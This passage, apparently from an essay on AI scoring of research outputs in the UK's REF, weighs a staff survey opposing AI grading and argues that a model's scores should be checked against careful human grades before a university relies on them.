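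Two-thirds of the almost 400 university staff surveyed by REF-AI, a study of AI in the REF, strongly opposed using AI in their institution's internal assessment of outputs. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so a majority would be strongly opposed even at the low end. But the sample averages only two or three people for each of the 157 institutions that took part in REF 2021. If people with strong views were more likely to answer, the true figure could be well below two-thirds, and a larger survey recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

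The result still matters to a university considering the scores. Internal grades can affect a person's reputation and prospects, and staff may want a colleague to read their work even if a model would give the same grade. Resentment could also make people less willing to take part, and the Sheffield study depended on authors' permission. The reaction to CRANE suggests opposition can force an organisation to reverse its decisions, whether or not the scores were accurate.

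Whether staff oppose a scoring system or universities use it does not show how accurate it is. A university can adopt a system that ranks articles badly because it is cheap and nobody notices the errors. Errors are especially hard to notice in the REF, which does not release grades for individual outputs. A university could see from the 2021 results that its internal grades had been too generous overall, but not whether it had chosen the right articles. To find out whether a model would choose better, a university has to compare the model's scores with careful human grades for its own articles before relying on the model.
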